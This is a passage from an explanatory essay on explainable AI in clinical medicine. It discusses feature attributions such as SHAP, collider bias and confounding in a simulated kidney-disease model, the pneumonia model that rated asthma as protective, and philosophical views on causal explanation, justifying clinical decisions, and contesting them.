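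In the simulation, older people are more likely to get kidney disease, but older age predicts a lower risk because the analysis includes only people in hospital. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 younger people and 50 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. Half of those with the disease go to hospital, which makes 10 younger and 25 older patients. Another 30 younger and 225 older people are there for other reasons. In the hospital, 10 of the 40 younger patients (25%) have kidney disease, compared with 25 of the 250 older patients (10%). This is called *collider bias* because the effects of age and kidney disease "collide" in hospital admission.

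Carriero and colleagues do not consider this a fault in the model. The pattern is real among hospital patients, so it may be worth keeping if doctors use the model in similar hospitals, though the pattern probably would not hold in a general practice. A bar that points the wrong way is therefore weak evidence that a model is working badly.

Diabetes causes both the insulin prescription and the kidney disease, and this *confounding* gives insulin its long bar. Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would have mattered much less to the model's predictions if they had recorded diabetes and included it as an input. Adding that variable would have shrunk the bar without any change in the patients, the drug or the disease.

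A doctor who acts on the chart could harm the patient. In the two-feature model from the previous section, a patient with hypertension and an insulin prescription has a predicted risk of 60%, and removing the prescription from the input lowers it to 20%. If the doctor stopped the drug, the score would fall by two-thirds while the patient's diabetes went untreated. The new score would also be wrong, since the model learned it from people who had no insulin prescription, mostly because they had no diabetes.

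Carriero and colleagues give the example of SCORE-2, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A patient who hears that their risk is high will probably ask why and what they can do about it, and both are questions about causes. Software can easily find changes to the inputs that would lower the score, but making those changes in real life might not lower the risk.

Carriero and colleagues sort these aims using a framework from the statistician Galit Shmueli. *Description* summarizes patterns in data, *prediction* estimates an outcome for a new patient, and *explanation* identifies causes. The kidney model is built for prediction. Its SHAP chart is description, even though it is called "explainable AI". It describes how the model works and, through the model, which patterns were in the development data.

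Epidemiologists know the same problem in transparent regression models as the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table in which medical papers often print their results. The fallacy is to treat every coefficient in that table as the effect of its variable. Carriero and colleagues point out that the assumptions needed to estimate a causal effect usually hold for at most one variable, such as the treatment under study.

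The simulation can't show how often real charts mislead in these ways, because Carriero and colleagues chose a diagram that would produce all three problems. It does show that good accuracy and calibration don't rule these problems out. Working out which bars match causes would be much harder with hundreds of features and incomplete knowledge of the disease than it was with four features.

### Causes inside the computer

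The label "correlation box" combines two claims. *Context-dependent Explainability and Contestability for Trustworthy Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Güzey, Uçar and colleagues, 2022) quotes the remark that "Machine learning is itself a correlation box", where the box is the model, which learned from correlations. The paper also makes a separate, fair complaint that local explanations generally clarify a model's inner workings and not the causal relationships of the real world. If an explanation is faithful, the insulin entry helps to cause the 60% prediction rather than merely correlating with it.

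In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, the philosopher David Watson (2022) imagines a patient called Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. If lowering only the heart rate in Jack's record removes the diagnosis, then the heart rate caused the prediction. Such causal questions are easy to answer as long as the model stays fixed, it always gives the same output for the same input, and researchers can query it freely. There are no hidden confounders, and researchers can rerun the model to see what it would have predicted from a different record.

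None of this holds for Jack's body, where his heart rate may only be a proxy for a biological process that nobody has measured. Watson concludes that the demand for faithful explanations is ambiguous until someone specifies whether the explanations should be faithful to the model or to the patient.

*Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from CHAI, a British research hub on health AI, is stricter. It warns against treating SHAP and LIME as causal explanations even of the model itself, and contrasts them with ReX, a tool that looks for the parts of an image that are sufficient to produce the model's classification. Both positions have some merit. Each step in SHAP's calculation is a small experiment on the model, but the bar in a published SHAP chart is an average over many of these experiments, so it may not match the effect of any single change, as the two-feature model showed.

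*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a version of SHAP meant to include causes outside the computer. When it sets a feature to the patient's value, it also lets that change affect the features that depend on it in the real world. For example, the model from the previous section predicts 50% for anyone with hypertension and 10% for everyone else. If half of the patients smoke, and smoking raises the chance of hypertension from 25% to 75%, the average prediction is 30%. For a smoker with hypertension, ordinary SHAP attributes the whole rise of 20 points to hypertension and none to smoking. In the causal version, setting smoking first raises the expected prediction to 40%, and then setting hypertension raises it to 50%. If hypertension is set first, it accounts for all 20 points. Averaged over the two orders, smoking gets 5 points and hypertension gets 15.

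This corrects the misleading result for smoking, but someone has to specify that smoking causes hypertension. Carriero and colleagues object that such methods assume a complete causal diagram, which is rarely available for clinical models with many variables. Even with a perfect diagram, insulin would keep its bar, because the method still divides up the *prediction*, and the kidney model's prediction depends on the insulin entry.

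Watson suggests matching the method to the purpose. Someone checking whether a model discriminates by race should use the interventional version of SHAP, which treats features as independent, because the question is about the model. Someone who trusts the model and wants to learn about the disease should use a version that accounts for correlations between features, together with an explicit causal model of the patient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* assigns the versions differently, listing the discovery of mechanisms among the uses of the interventional one. In the kidney example the choice hardly matters, because diabetes is not in the record and neither version could reveal it.

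### When a sign is enough

Doctors often rely on signs that do not cause the disease they indicate. A fever, for example, does not cause an infection, but it is a good reason to look for one. Güzey and colleagues describe another example, from premature babies. The heart rate of a baby with sepsis often becomes less variable before the baby looks ill, sometimes as much as a day before. In a randomized trial with 3,003 babies of very low birth weight, continuous monitoring of an index based on this variability reduced deaths from 10.2% to 8.1%. The heart rate pattern does not make the babies ill, and the benefit presumably came from treating the infection earlier.

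A defender of feature attributions can reasonably say that critics hold them to the wrong standard, because an effect of a disease may be more useful for diagnosis than a cause. If the condition causes the features, as Janzing and colleagues remark it may, the features are ordinary medical signs.

A chart does not show whether a feature is a reliable sign of disease. CHAI's example is a patient whom a model flags for sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. A doctor will naturally infer that sepsis has lowered the blood pressure and that the patient needs urgent treatment. This is plausible, but it assumes that the model has learned something clinically relevant. CHAI also shows a model that correctly identified brain cancer in a scan, although the explanation highlighted the patient's eyeball. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*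 (Boge and Mosig, 2024) reports a similar problem with an X-ray system for pneumonia, which had learned to recognize images from an emergency room's machine because patients there had pneumonia more often.

Low blood pressure and the mark of an X-ray machine can both be associated with disease in a dataset. Sepsis lowers blood pressure in every hospital, but the machine's mark helps predict disease only where the sickest patients are X-rayed on that machine. To tell these two kinds of association apart, doctors need some causal knowledge of why the association exists, though they don't need to believe that the sign causes the disease.

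Step 3 of the critique therefore needs a qualification. An association can help justify a diagnosis or a further test if the doctor knows independently that it is a reliable sign. So the insulin prescription could be a good reason to check the kidneys, but it is no reason to change the insulin, because a choice of treatment depends on what the treatment would do.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

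The best-known argument for looking at a model's associations comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network was the most accurate method. On one dataset, it gave a higher risk score to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the data had produced the rule that patients with asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

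The pattern was real. Patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home might have sent home patients with asthma, who were in great danger without that treatment.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received extra care and would appear to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too but let them correct it by changing a single number.

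Knowledge from outside the data exposed the fault. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says that nobody needs a medical background to question the rule, because people already know that asthma is bad for the lungs. Doctors on the project then explained the pattern. They knew how hospitals treat such patients, and that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The team also knew what the predictions were for. The association is dangerous for deciding whom to admit, but Caruana points out that an insurer estimating its future costs would want a model that includes the lower death rate, since the insurer's patients will get the intensive treatment.

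Testing on more patients would not have helped, because the patients in the test data had received the same care. Accuracy on past cases is therefore not always enough. Watson argues that the model's errors could be much larger in a hospital that relied on it to prioritize patients, because doctors there would no longer give people with asthma the extra care that had kept them alive.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients to train a newer kind of interpretable model. It adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, all of which a doctor can inspect or redraw. On these data, it was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, including random forests. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, two patterns nobody had noticed in the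 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before removing the patterns from the model. They warned against interpreting the model causally, because adding or removing correlated features would change its curves.

The case is good evidence that looking at associations can prevent harm. It is weaker evidence for post hoc explanations, because the team found the problem in a separate, readable model. A faithful SHAP chart of the neural network might also have revealed it, but someone would have had to look at the chart for a patient with asthma and find the short or negative bar for asthma suspicious.

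Like age in the kidney simulation, asthma is a known risk factor that appears to be protective, and in both cases the data really contain that pattern. Yet Carriero and colleagues would consider leaving age as it is, while Caruana's team thought the asthma pattern too dangerous to use. The kidney model estimates who has a disease now, among hospital patients like those it learned from. The pneumonia model would have helped decide who gets the same care that made its low-risk predictions for asthma patients correct. A doctor could not see this difference in a bar chart, even one that represented the model accurately.

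### Does a medical explanation have to be causal?

Some philosophers and scientists think that explainable AI has set its standard too low. Boge and Mosig ask why medicine, which rests on science, should accept much weaker explanations from AI than from anything else. They place most diagnostic AI on the lowest rung of Pearl's "ladder of causation", which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). A randomized trial can lift a system to the second rung by showing that using it changes patients' outcomes. They think trust will often require an explanation as well.

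The critique's main historical example is scurvy. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured it, in what many people regard as the first controlled trial. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy kept failing for no apparent reason. Lemon juice did not work if it had been boiled or had touched copper, and limes were less effective than lemons. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures and led to a cheap synthetic treatment.

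The story shows how much an explanation can improve a treatment that already works. It doesn't show that the navy should have waited for one, since lemons helped sailors before anyone could explain why. Boge and Mosig themselves mention lithium, which doctors prescribe for bipolar disorder because randomized trials support it, although its mechanism remains uncertain. Cases like this support Alex London's defense of acting on well-tested associations. Mattioli and Pelillo contrast London's view with those of Boge and Mosig and of Christian Herzog, who argues that accuracy is not a sufficient basis for trust without justification, transparency and accountability.

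Boge and Mosig propose that an AI explanation should lead to a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Suppose a network classifies a tissue slide as cancerous and highlights some areas of it. The hypothesis might be that the highlighted areas contain tumor. Researchers could test this by staining the tissue for known cancer genes, or by cutting out the highlighted areas with a laser and looking for mutations. In the pathology studies Boge and Mosig reviewed, such tests were possible but nobody had carried them out systematically. The hypothesis in this example is about where the tumor is, so an explanation can lead to a testable hypothesis without naming a cause.

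Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, add that a good test should separate a hypothesis from its rivals. Otherwise researchers can always invent a plausible story to fit the highlights. They borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis $H$ explains new evidence $E$, given what is already known, $B$:

$$\mathcal{E}(E,H\mid B)=\frac{P(H\mid E\wedge B)-P(H\mid \neg E\wedge B)}{P(H\mid E\wedge B)+P(H\mid \neg E\wedge B)}$$

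The measure runs from −1, when $H$ would perfectly explain the absence of the evidence, to 1, when it perfectly explains the evidence. In the kidney chart, insulin's long bar fits both the hypothesis that the drug damages kidneys and the hypothesis that it marks patients with diabetes. To separate them, researchers could add diabetes to the data, retrain the model and see whether insulin's bar nearly disappears. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally likely at first, and the bar has a 90% chance of disappearing if insulin is only a marker and a 10% chance if it is harmful. If the bar disappears, the probability of the marker hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%, and the measure is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8 for the marker hypothesis and −0.8 for the harm hypothesis. If the bar doesn't disappear, the probability of the marker hypothesis falls to 10%.

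Those percentages are invented, and data from real patients would not justify such confidence. People on insulin may have more severe diabetes than people who manage without it, so the bar could remain even if the drug were harmless. But the exercise shows how a feature attribution can contribute to causal knowledge by raising a question that researchers must answer with other data. Boge and Mosig accept this role for attributions. They think explanation methods can support real scientific understanding, but only as part of a larger research process. A doctor seeing a patient can rarely carry out such a process.

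Others judge an explanation by its effect on the person who receives it. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) argue that "explainable medicine" needs more than explainable AI. They coined "causability", modelled on "usability", for a quality of explanations that researchers could measure. Mattioli and Pelillo describe it as the degree to which an explanation helps a human expert reach a causal understanding. By this standard, the kidney chart might be a good explanation for a kidney specialist, who would think of diabetes at once, but a poor one for a patient.

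The strict view is also complicated by disagreement about what a causal explanation in medicine is. Mattioli and Pelillo survey several accounts. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson require evidence of both a statistical dependence and a mechanism that could produce it. The kidney chart is at best evidence of a dependence. Ren Zong Qiu thinks that most diseases come from a "web" of genetic, social, environmental and behavioral factors, so looking for *the* cause is a mistake. Kenneth Schaffner accepts causes that only raise the probability of a disease, but still distinguishes them from mere correlations. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) are highly critical of post hoc explanations, but in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* they define a scientific explanation broadly enough to include justifications from domain knowledge or empirical evidence as well as from causal relationships.

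These disagreements support Mattioli and Pelillo's view that the standard depends on the task. Boge and Mosig also accept several kinds of explanation, although they want all of them to be testable. Pluralism seems the most sensible position, as long as each chart still has to meet the standard its actual use requires. Two tasks can require different standards even when both are about causes. Mattioli and Pelillo note that emergency doctors look for an immediate cause they can change, while preventive medicine is more concerned with distant causes such as lifestyle. For the patient with the 60% risk, an emergency doctor would want to lower the blood pressure, and a family doctor would also want to know about the smoking. A chart that ranks smoking last might do no harm in the emergency room, but it could lead the family doctor to drop the advice that would have prevented the hypertension.

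## Justifiability: what gives a clinician good reason to act on a prediction

The patient with the 60% risk has a scan coming up, and the contrast dye could harm weak kidneys. The doctor could know every cause of kidney disease and still not know whether to postpone the scan, because that also depends on how much harm a delay could do and on what the patient wants. A decision is *justifiable* if someone can give good reasons for it to the people it affects.

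Researchers were asking for justifiability as early as 2018. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) pointed out that a pattern of lab results may strongly affect a model without meaning anything obvious to a doctor, and called for models that justify "the predictive path itself". In their 2026 paper on justifiability, Babic and colleagues expect people to supply the ethical justification and doubt that a machine should do it.

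### Explaining an output and justifying an action

Babic and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action. A *motivating reason* is whatever moves a person to act. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favor of the action, whether or not it moved anyone. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood. He donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because he also knows his doctor could test him without putting other people at risk.

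Appeal courts already make this distinction. An appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and generally does not ask what actually motivated the trial judge, who might be a former prosecutor sympathetic to the police. Babic and colleagues want people to judge AI-assisted decisions in the same way.

They argue that LIME and SHAP are supposed to provide motivating reasons but provide neither motivating reasons nor good normative ones. Suppose Tom needs a new kidney and learns that an algorithm has placed him low in the queue. A bar chart from LIME or SHAP would not give him the motivating reason, because these tools only approximate the algorithm. It would not give him a good normative reason either, because the approximation does not reliably track what matters morally, such as how badly he needs the kidney or how likely the transplant is to succeed. In their extreme version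 of the case, Tom is one of 50 young, healthy Black patients who all rank below 50 older white patients in poor health. It is hard to see what could justify that order, however well someone explained it.

The complaint about approximation is the weaker part of this argument, since better software might resolve it. "Motivating reason" is also an awkward term, because a model has no motives. It is clearer to say the insulin prescription helps *explain* the 60%. The prescription can also help justify some actions, such as checking the kidneys, but not others, such as stopping the insulin. So a list of features can contain good reasons for a decision, but a clinician can't tell from the list alone which features are good reasons, or which actions they support.

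The reasons for postponing the scan can be put in a simple formula. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient has kidney disease, $H$ the harm that the dye would do to diseased kidneys, and $D$ the harm of a delay. If the dye is safe for healthy kidneys, postponing is the better choice on average when

$$p\,H > D$$

At 60%, the doctor should postpone if the harm from the dye would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as the delay. At 10%, it would have to be more than ten times as bad. The model supplies only $p$. The bars are not in the formula, so they should affect the decision only by changing what the doctor believes about $p$, $H$ or $D$.

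The values of $H$ and $D$ depend partly on the patient. For this reason, Holm (2023) argues in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that an AI output can never determine a medical decision by itself, no matter how accurate it is. Holm imagines a patient, Hannah, for whom a treatment might be very bad because it would end an activity she finds important. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts when a patient will die. Explaining how the model reached its prediction would not settle whether to tell the patient.

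### Two views of what the doctor needs

Holm distinguishes two answers to the question of when a doctor may use a black-box output:

- On the *Explanation View*, the doctor is justified only if someone offers them a post hoc explanation that enables them to understand why the model produced the output.
- On the *Validation View*, the doctor is justified if the model has passed the kind of safety and reliability testing that drugs and medical devices undergo.

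The Explanation View states a necessary condition and the Validation View a sufficient one, so they conflict only over a well-tested model that comes without an explanation. One can also reject both views and think that a doctor needs something besides test results, but not an explanation of the output.

The best-known defense of relying on tested performance is Alex London's argument that clinicians already use treatments whose mechanisms are unknown. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) report in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that London thinks such treatments are common because the causal systems in medicine are still very poorly understood. Aspirin is the usual example, and Babic and colleagues add that researchers still do not fully understand how paracetamol works. London also argues, as Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy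 is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, that if hospitals choose a less accurate model because they can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

A plausible explanation can also do harm. For decades, surgeons preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong.

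*The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) also concludes that clinical decisions do not always require knowledge of causes. Its title comes from a remark by a member of the team that built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool for detecting sepsis. Doctors poorly understand the mechanisms of sepsis, so it is unclear what explaining how the model works would achieve.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) base their defense of such algorithms on a theory of knowledge they call "computational reliabilism". It holds that people are justified in believing a model's results if they come from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. On this view, if a reliable program recommends a dose of chemotherapy, the doctor can justifiably believe the dose is right without knowing how the program arrived at it.

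Reliability in this sense requires more than a high test score. Buijsman's example is a program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. Even if it did well in a technical test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is a poor guide to crime. This added requirement makes the theory more plausible, but it also brings back the need for a little transparency, since experts must at least know what information the model uses to make such a check.

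Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation software only moves the problem. If a second program shows how a black box uses the size, shape and color of a mole to diagnose skin cancer, the user needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a fair warning, but reliabilists can reply that if testing can justify trust in the black box, then testing how well the explanations match the black box should be able to justify trust in the explanations. However, such tests of LIME and SHAP have had mixed results.

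Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result, but that acting on it takes further deliberation. Their position is therefore weaker than the Validation View, if "using" an output means acting on it.

Holm leans towards the Explanation View, at least for decisions that doctors and patients should make together. In a case Holm takes from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, a black box ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the likely side effects. The doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Holm thinks the patient then lacks information she needs for an informed choice.

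She surely does, but LIME or SHAP would not supply it. Their bars might show that tumor size and her age pushed the operation up the ranking. She wants to know what is likely to happen to her with each treatment, and how anyone knows. She could learn that from evidence comparing the treatments, even if the model stayed opaque. Holm's case therefore shows that doctors owe patients reasons for a recommendation, which differs from the Explanation View's demand. Holm argues only that better explanation methods are possible in principle, and does not defend current ones in particular.

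### What testing leaves open

Critics of the Validation View reply that a model is not much like a drug. Aspirin works the same way every year, but many algorithms change as they receive new data, as Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) note in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. Even a model that stays the same can become wrong when the world changes. In their example, a toxic factory makes severe cancer more likely in a certain zip code, and a model correctly learns that patients from there are at higher risk. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model hasn't changed, so it now overestimates their risk.

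Such an error is hard to notice, because surgeons may remove tumors that would never have become a threat, and nobody can tell afterwards that the operations were unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomized trials could reveal the problem. But a feature attribution might also help. If it showed that the zip code contributed heavily to the prediction, a local doctor who knew that the factory had closed would have a good reason to doubt the output. The model's old test results could not provide that reason.

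A model can also be right on average but wrong about a recognizable group of patients. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 60% risk of kidney disease, and 60 of them have it, so the model is perfectly calibrated at that score. Suppose too that ten of the 100 received insulin only briefly, because steroid treatment had raised their blood sugar, and that only one of those ten has kidney disease. The risk is then 10% for that group and about 66% for the other 90. A doctor who knows that a patient received insulin for this reason should not use the 60% figure, even though the model's validation was sound.

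Drugs have the same limitation, because a treatment that helps most people in a trial may not help the next patient. Doctors allow for what they know about the individual, and London's argument allows them to do the same with a prediction. But then validation gives doctors a starting point, and they need to know enough about the model to depart from its predictions sensibly.

The doctor also needs to know what the model is predicting. Pierce and colleagues describe a review of models for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be mild or fatal. The models used 44 different definitions of it. Most developers claimed to follow one widely accepted international definition, but they interpreted it differently, and most interpretations ignored its most informative sign, how much urine the patient produces. Even the patient's weight could mean a measurement, an estimate or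 an ideal weight for someone of that age and sex.

A 60% risk of acute kidney injury could therefore call for different treatment depending on the model. A bar chart would not show this, because it divides up the 60% without defining it. Pierce and colleagues make clear definitions a strict requirement, which they call "semantic transparency". They otherwise stay close to the Validation View, arguing that accuracy is enough to justify treating today's patient as long as researchers keep looking for causal explanations that would improve the care of future patients.

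### When the doctor and the model agree

Suppose the doctor has found protein in the patient's urine, suspects kidney disease, and then sees the 60% prediction. The longest bars belong to the insulin prescription and hypertension. On both views, the doctor may use the prediction if the model is well tested and the chart is accurate.

The agreement is worth more if the doctor's suspicion came from evidence the model didn't use. The kidney model doesn't use urine tests, so the protein and the 60% estimate are largely separate evidence, and together they make a stronger case than either alone. If the doctor had suspected kidney disease because of the insulin and the high blood pressure, the 60% would mostly reflect the same evidence in a more precise form. The doctor needs a list of the model's inputs to avoid counting evidence twice. The bars also give a rough idea of how much each input mattered.

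Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, see a further benefit. They imagine a nurse who has a gut feeling that a patient with breathing trouble is going into cardiac arrest. A model makes the same prediction, and its explanation highlights the patient's breathing pattern. The nurse can now put the hunch into words and look for the same pattern in future patients. This would be valuable if the pattern really is a sign of cardiac arrest. But the explanation might also give the nurse a respectable reason for a judgment made on other grounds, and people who think they have just been proved right have little incentive to check.

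### When they disagree and the bars look plausible

In another version of the case, the patient's kidney tests were normal last month, so the doctor thinks kidney disease is unlikely. The model still gives 60%, and the bars for insulin and hypertension make medical sense.

Kidney tests are not among the model's inputs, so the doctor can combine the two judgments by adjusting the 60% for the test result. Suppose that, among patients with this score, a recent normal result is ten times as common in those without the disease as in those with it. Before the adjustment, the odds of disease are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Dividing by ten gives 0.15, or a probability of about 13%. At that risk, postponing the scan makes sense only if the dye would do nearly eight times as much harm as the delay.

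This calculation uses the model's output, its calibration and its list of inputs, but no explanation of the output. Buijsman reports a similar suggestion from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, that people can reconcile their own judgment with a model's if they know which features it used. Buijsman doubts that this works in practice, since people often handle disagreement badly. In one experiment Buijsman describes, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of a system that was right 86% of the time. When its answer differed from theirs, they kept their first answer in 72% of cases.

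With the two-feature model from earlier, plausible bars are not a sign that the model is right about a particular patient. Every patient with hypertension and an insulin prescription gets a score of 60% and the same bars, but 40 in 100 of them do not have kidney disease. In larger models, patients with the same score can have different bars, and some patterns of bars might go with more errors than others, but a hospital would have to test that.

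Plausible bars are more useful as a prompt to look at the record again. A doctor who had missed the insulin prescription might realize that the patient has diabetes and take the risk more seriously. Or the doctor might discover that the insulin was for a brief reaction to steroids and take the risk less seriously. In both cases, the good reason is what the doctor finds in the record.

Lim and colleagues call this sort of process "critical engagement". The practitioner looks at why the model made a recommendation, considers how that bears on their own judgment, and decides whether to change their mind. In the main example Lim and colleagues give, a doctor prefers one treatment, but a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, learns that people of this ethnicity are more likely to be genetically disposed to a certain disease, and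 changes the treatment.

Lim and colleagues argue that if the model were opaque, the doctor would face a dilemma. Ignoring a model that is more accurate than doctors would probably be worse for the patient. Deferring to it would mean the doctor acting against their own judgment without knowing why that judgment was wrong, which Lim and colleagues regard as a loss of integrity. The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel write that in such cases the disagreement "is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side".

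The dilemma is real when a model recommends a treatment and gives no other information. It is much less serious when the model gives a calibrated probability, which the doctor can combine with other evidence, such as the normal kidney tests. Doctors also accept lab results and specialists' opinions that they could not have worked out themselves, usually without threatening their integrity. Hospitals could avoid part of the problem by choosing models that estimate risks instead of models that only recommend treatments.

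Lim and colleagues think transparency gives hospitals one reason to prefer a model, but they do not claim it is necessary. They accept that accuracy, or speed in an emergency, may matter more. Savulescu could therefore co-write both this paper and the one on justifiability without contradicting himself. Lim and colleagues limit their argument to interpretable models and black boxes with highly faithful explanations, and leave open whether such explanations are possible for the most useful models. So the argument supports interpretable models more clearly than it supports LIME or SHAP.

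### When they disagree and the bars look absurd

Now suppose the patient is 30 and the doctor thinks kidney disease is unlikely at that age. The model gives 60%, and the chart shows that the patient's youth pushed the score *up*. The doctor knows that kidney disease becomes more common with age, so she concludes that the model is broken and ignores it.

In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, rejecting the prediction over an absurd-looking bar would be an error, because the pattern is real among hospital patients. But when the pneumonia model rated asthma as protective, a similar oddity was a sign that following the model's predictions could kill people. An absurd-looking bar is a good reason to ask how the pattern arose, but until that is known, it is a poor reason to reject the prediction or to act on it.

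This version is awkward for both views. The Validation View would correctly let the doctor rely on the kidney model, but it might also have let a hospital rely on the pneumonia model, which did well on past patients. The Explanation View requires an explanation that makes the output understandable, but here an accurate explanation has left the doctor more confused. Knowing who gets admitted to the hospital would help the doctor.

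Lim and colleagues discuss a more extreme example, from a paper by Muralidharan and others. A model recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a patient called Hal, and the explanation gives great weight to his love of badminton. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that Hal has learned nothing useful. Lim and colleagues reply that badminton may stand for an active lifestyle, so his doctor could use it to start a conversation about how he wants to live.

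That conversation would probably be worth having, but the reply overstates what the explanation contributes. The doctor has guessed what badminton stands for, and nobody has checked the guess. Holm calls the same problem with heat maps the "interpretability gap", and warns that doctors tend to fill it with whatever they themselves would have considered important. If the conversation reveals that Hal values being active more than living longer, that is a good reason to choose palliative care, and it would be equally good if badminton had not appeared in the explanation.

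Odd associations may be more useful in research, where there is time to test them. Lim and colleagues describe a model that predicted outcomes for cardiac-arrest patients on a machine that circulated their blood outside the body. The model linked survival to creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, which led researchers to develop a new score that included creatinine.

### Can the bars help to justify the decision?

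Hatherley and colleagues think a post hoc explanation can help clinicians justify their own decisions even if it does not justify the model's output. They would combine it with information about the system's reliability and known weaknesses, and with an "institutional explanation" of how the developers designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users.

The kidney case supports a limited version of this claim. The bars helped when they drew attention to something the doctor could check, such as the reason for the insulin prescription, and the result of that check became part of the justification. But much of the package that Hatherley and colleagues recommend is a record of testing and design, which would support the doctor's decision just as well without the bars. To show that the explanation contributes, they would need cases in which a doctor who has all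 the other information but not the explanation makes a less justified decision. The closed factory is probably one such case, if nobody has updated the list of weak points.

Hatherley and colleagues also note that a good justification need not be the actual reason for a decision. Suppose a manager rejects a proposal because it would threaten their own role, but tells everyone that there is no money. If there really is no money, that is a good justification. The problem is that the manager would still reject the proposal if money became available.

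Something similar could happen with the kidney patient. Suppose the doctor postpones the scan only because the score is high, then reads the bars and tells the patient that the reason is their diabetes. The patient might reply that they have never had diabetes and that the insulin was temporary. If the doctor would still postpone the scan, the patient has been disputing a reason the doctor never acted on.

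### Doctors rationalize too

Defenders of AI often object that critics apply a double standard, since doctors cannot always say how they reached a diagnosis either. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, write that doctors sometimes rely on intuition, and that their explanations may be partly "a post-hoc narrative" that fits the decision to a valid line of reasoning. Hatherley and colleagues add that human explanations are often biased and encourage overconfidence, yet medicine depends on them. They see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

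This is a convincing reply to the demand for perfect faithfulness. If patients can accept a doctor's reasons without a record of what happened in the doctor's brain, an explanation of a model does not have to reproduce every step of its computation. But the objection also weakens the case for explaining the model at all. London uses the same comparison to argue that well-tested models, like experienced doctors, can do without explanations.

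The comparison also overlooks that the two explanations are about different things. A doctor who says "there is protein in your urine, so we should check your kidneys" has given a normative reason for the check. A colleague can assess that reason whether the doctor thought of it before or after deciding, and it can be medically sound even if it played no part in the decision. A bar chart explains only the model's output and gives no such argument for a conclusion about the patient. If its explanation is wrong, the chart may have no remaining value.

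Buijsman defends human explanations, though they are imperfect, because other people can judge them when deciding whether to agree. Buijsman thinks the practice of giving them probably arose because it leads to better decisions. In Buijsman's view, people must be able to explain the final decision, but a doctor can sometimes do that without explaining the model used to reach it.

A hospital might use a second AI system to write a justification for every output, as Muralidharan and colleagues have proposed. Lim and colleagues accept that this could sometimes help, but worry about a system that can make any decision sound reasonable. They compare using one to a doctor hiring a skilled rhetorician to defend everything the doctor does. This would give patients no reason to trust the doctor more, and might well make them trust the doctor less.

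## Contestability: what a patient or doctor needs in order to challenge a decision

Suppose the doctor postpones the scan because of the 60% risk and explains why, but the patient still thinks the decision is wrong. To contest it, the patient needs relevant grounds and a real chance of changing it. Doctors may need to challenge decisions too, for example when a hospital's rules require them to act on a score they don't believe.

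Several familiar patients' rights fall short of this. An *informed* patient knows that a model produced the 60%, but may have no way to dispute it. A patient who *consents* gives permission, and as *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* puts it, "consent is not contestability". Patients can also *refuse* treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, according to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which discusses AI in Britain's National Health Service. It is less clear that they could stop a laboratory from using AI to analyze their tissue samples. But refusal can only stop something from being done, and this patient wants a scan that the doctor has put off.

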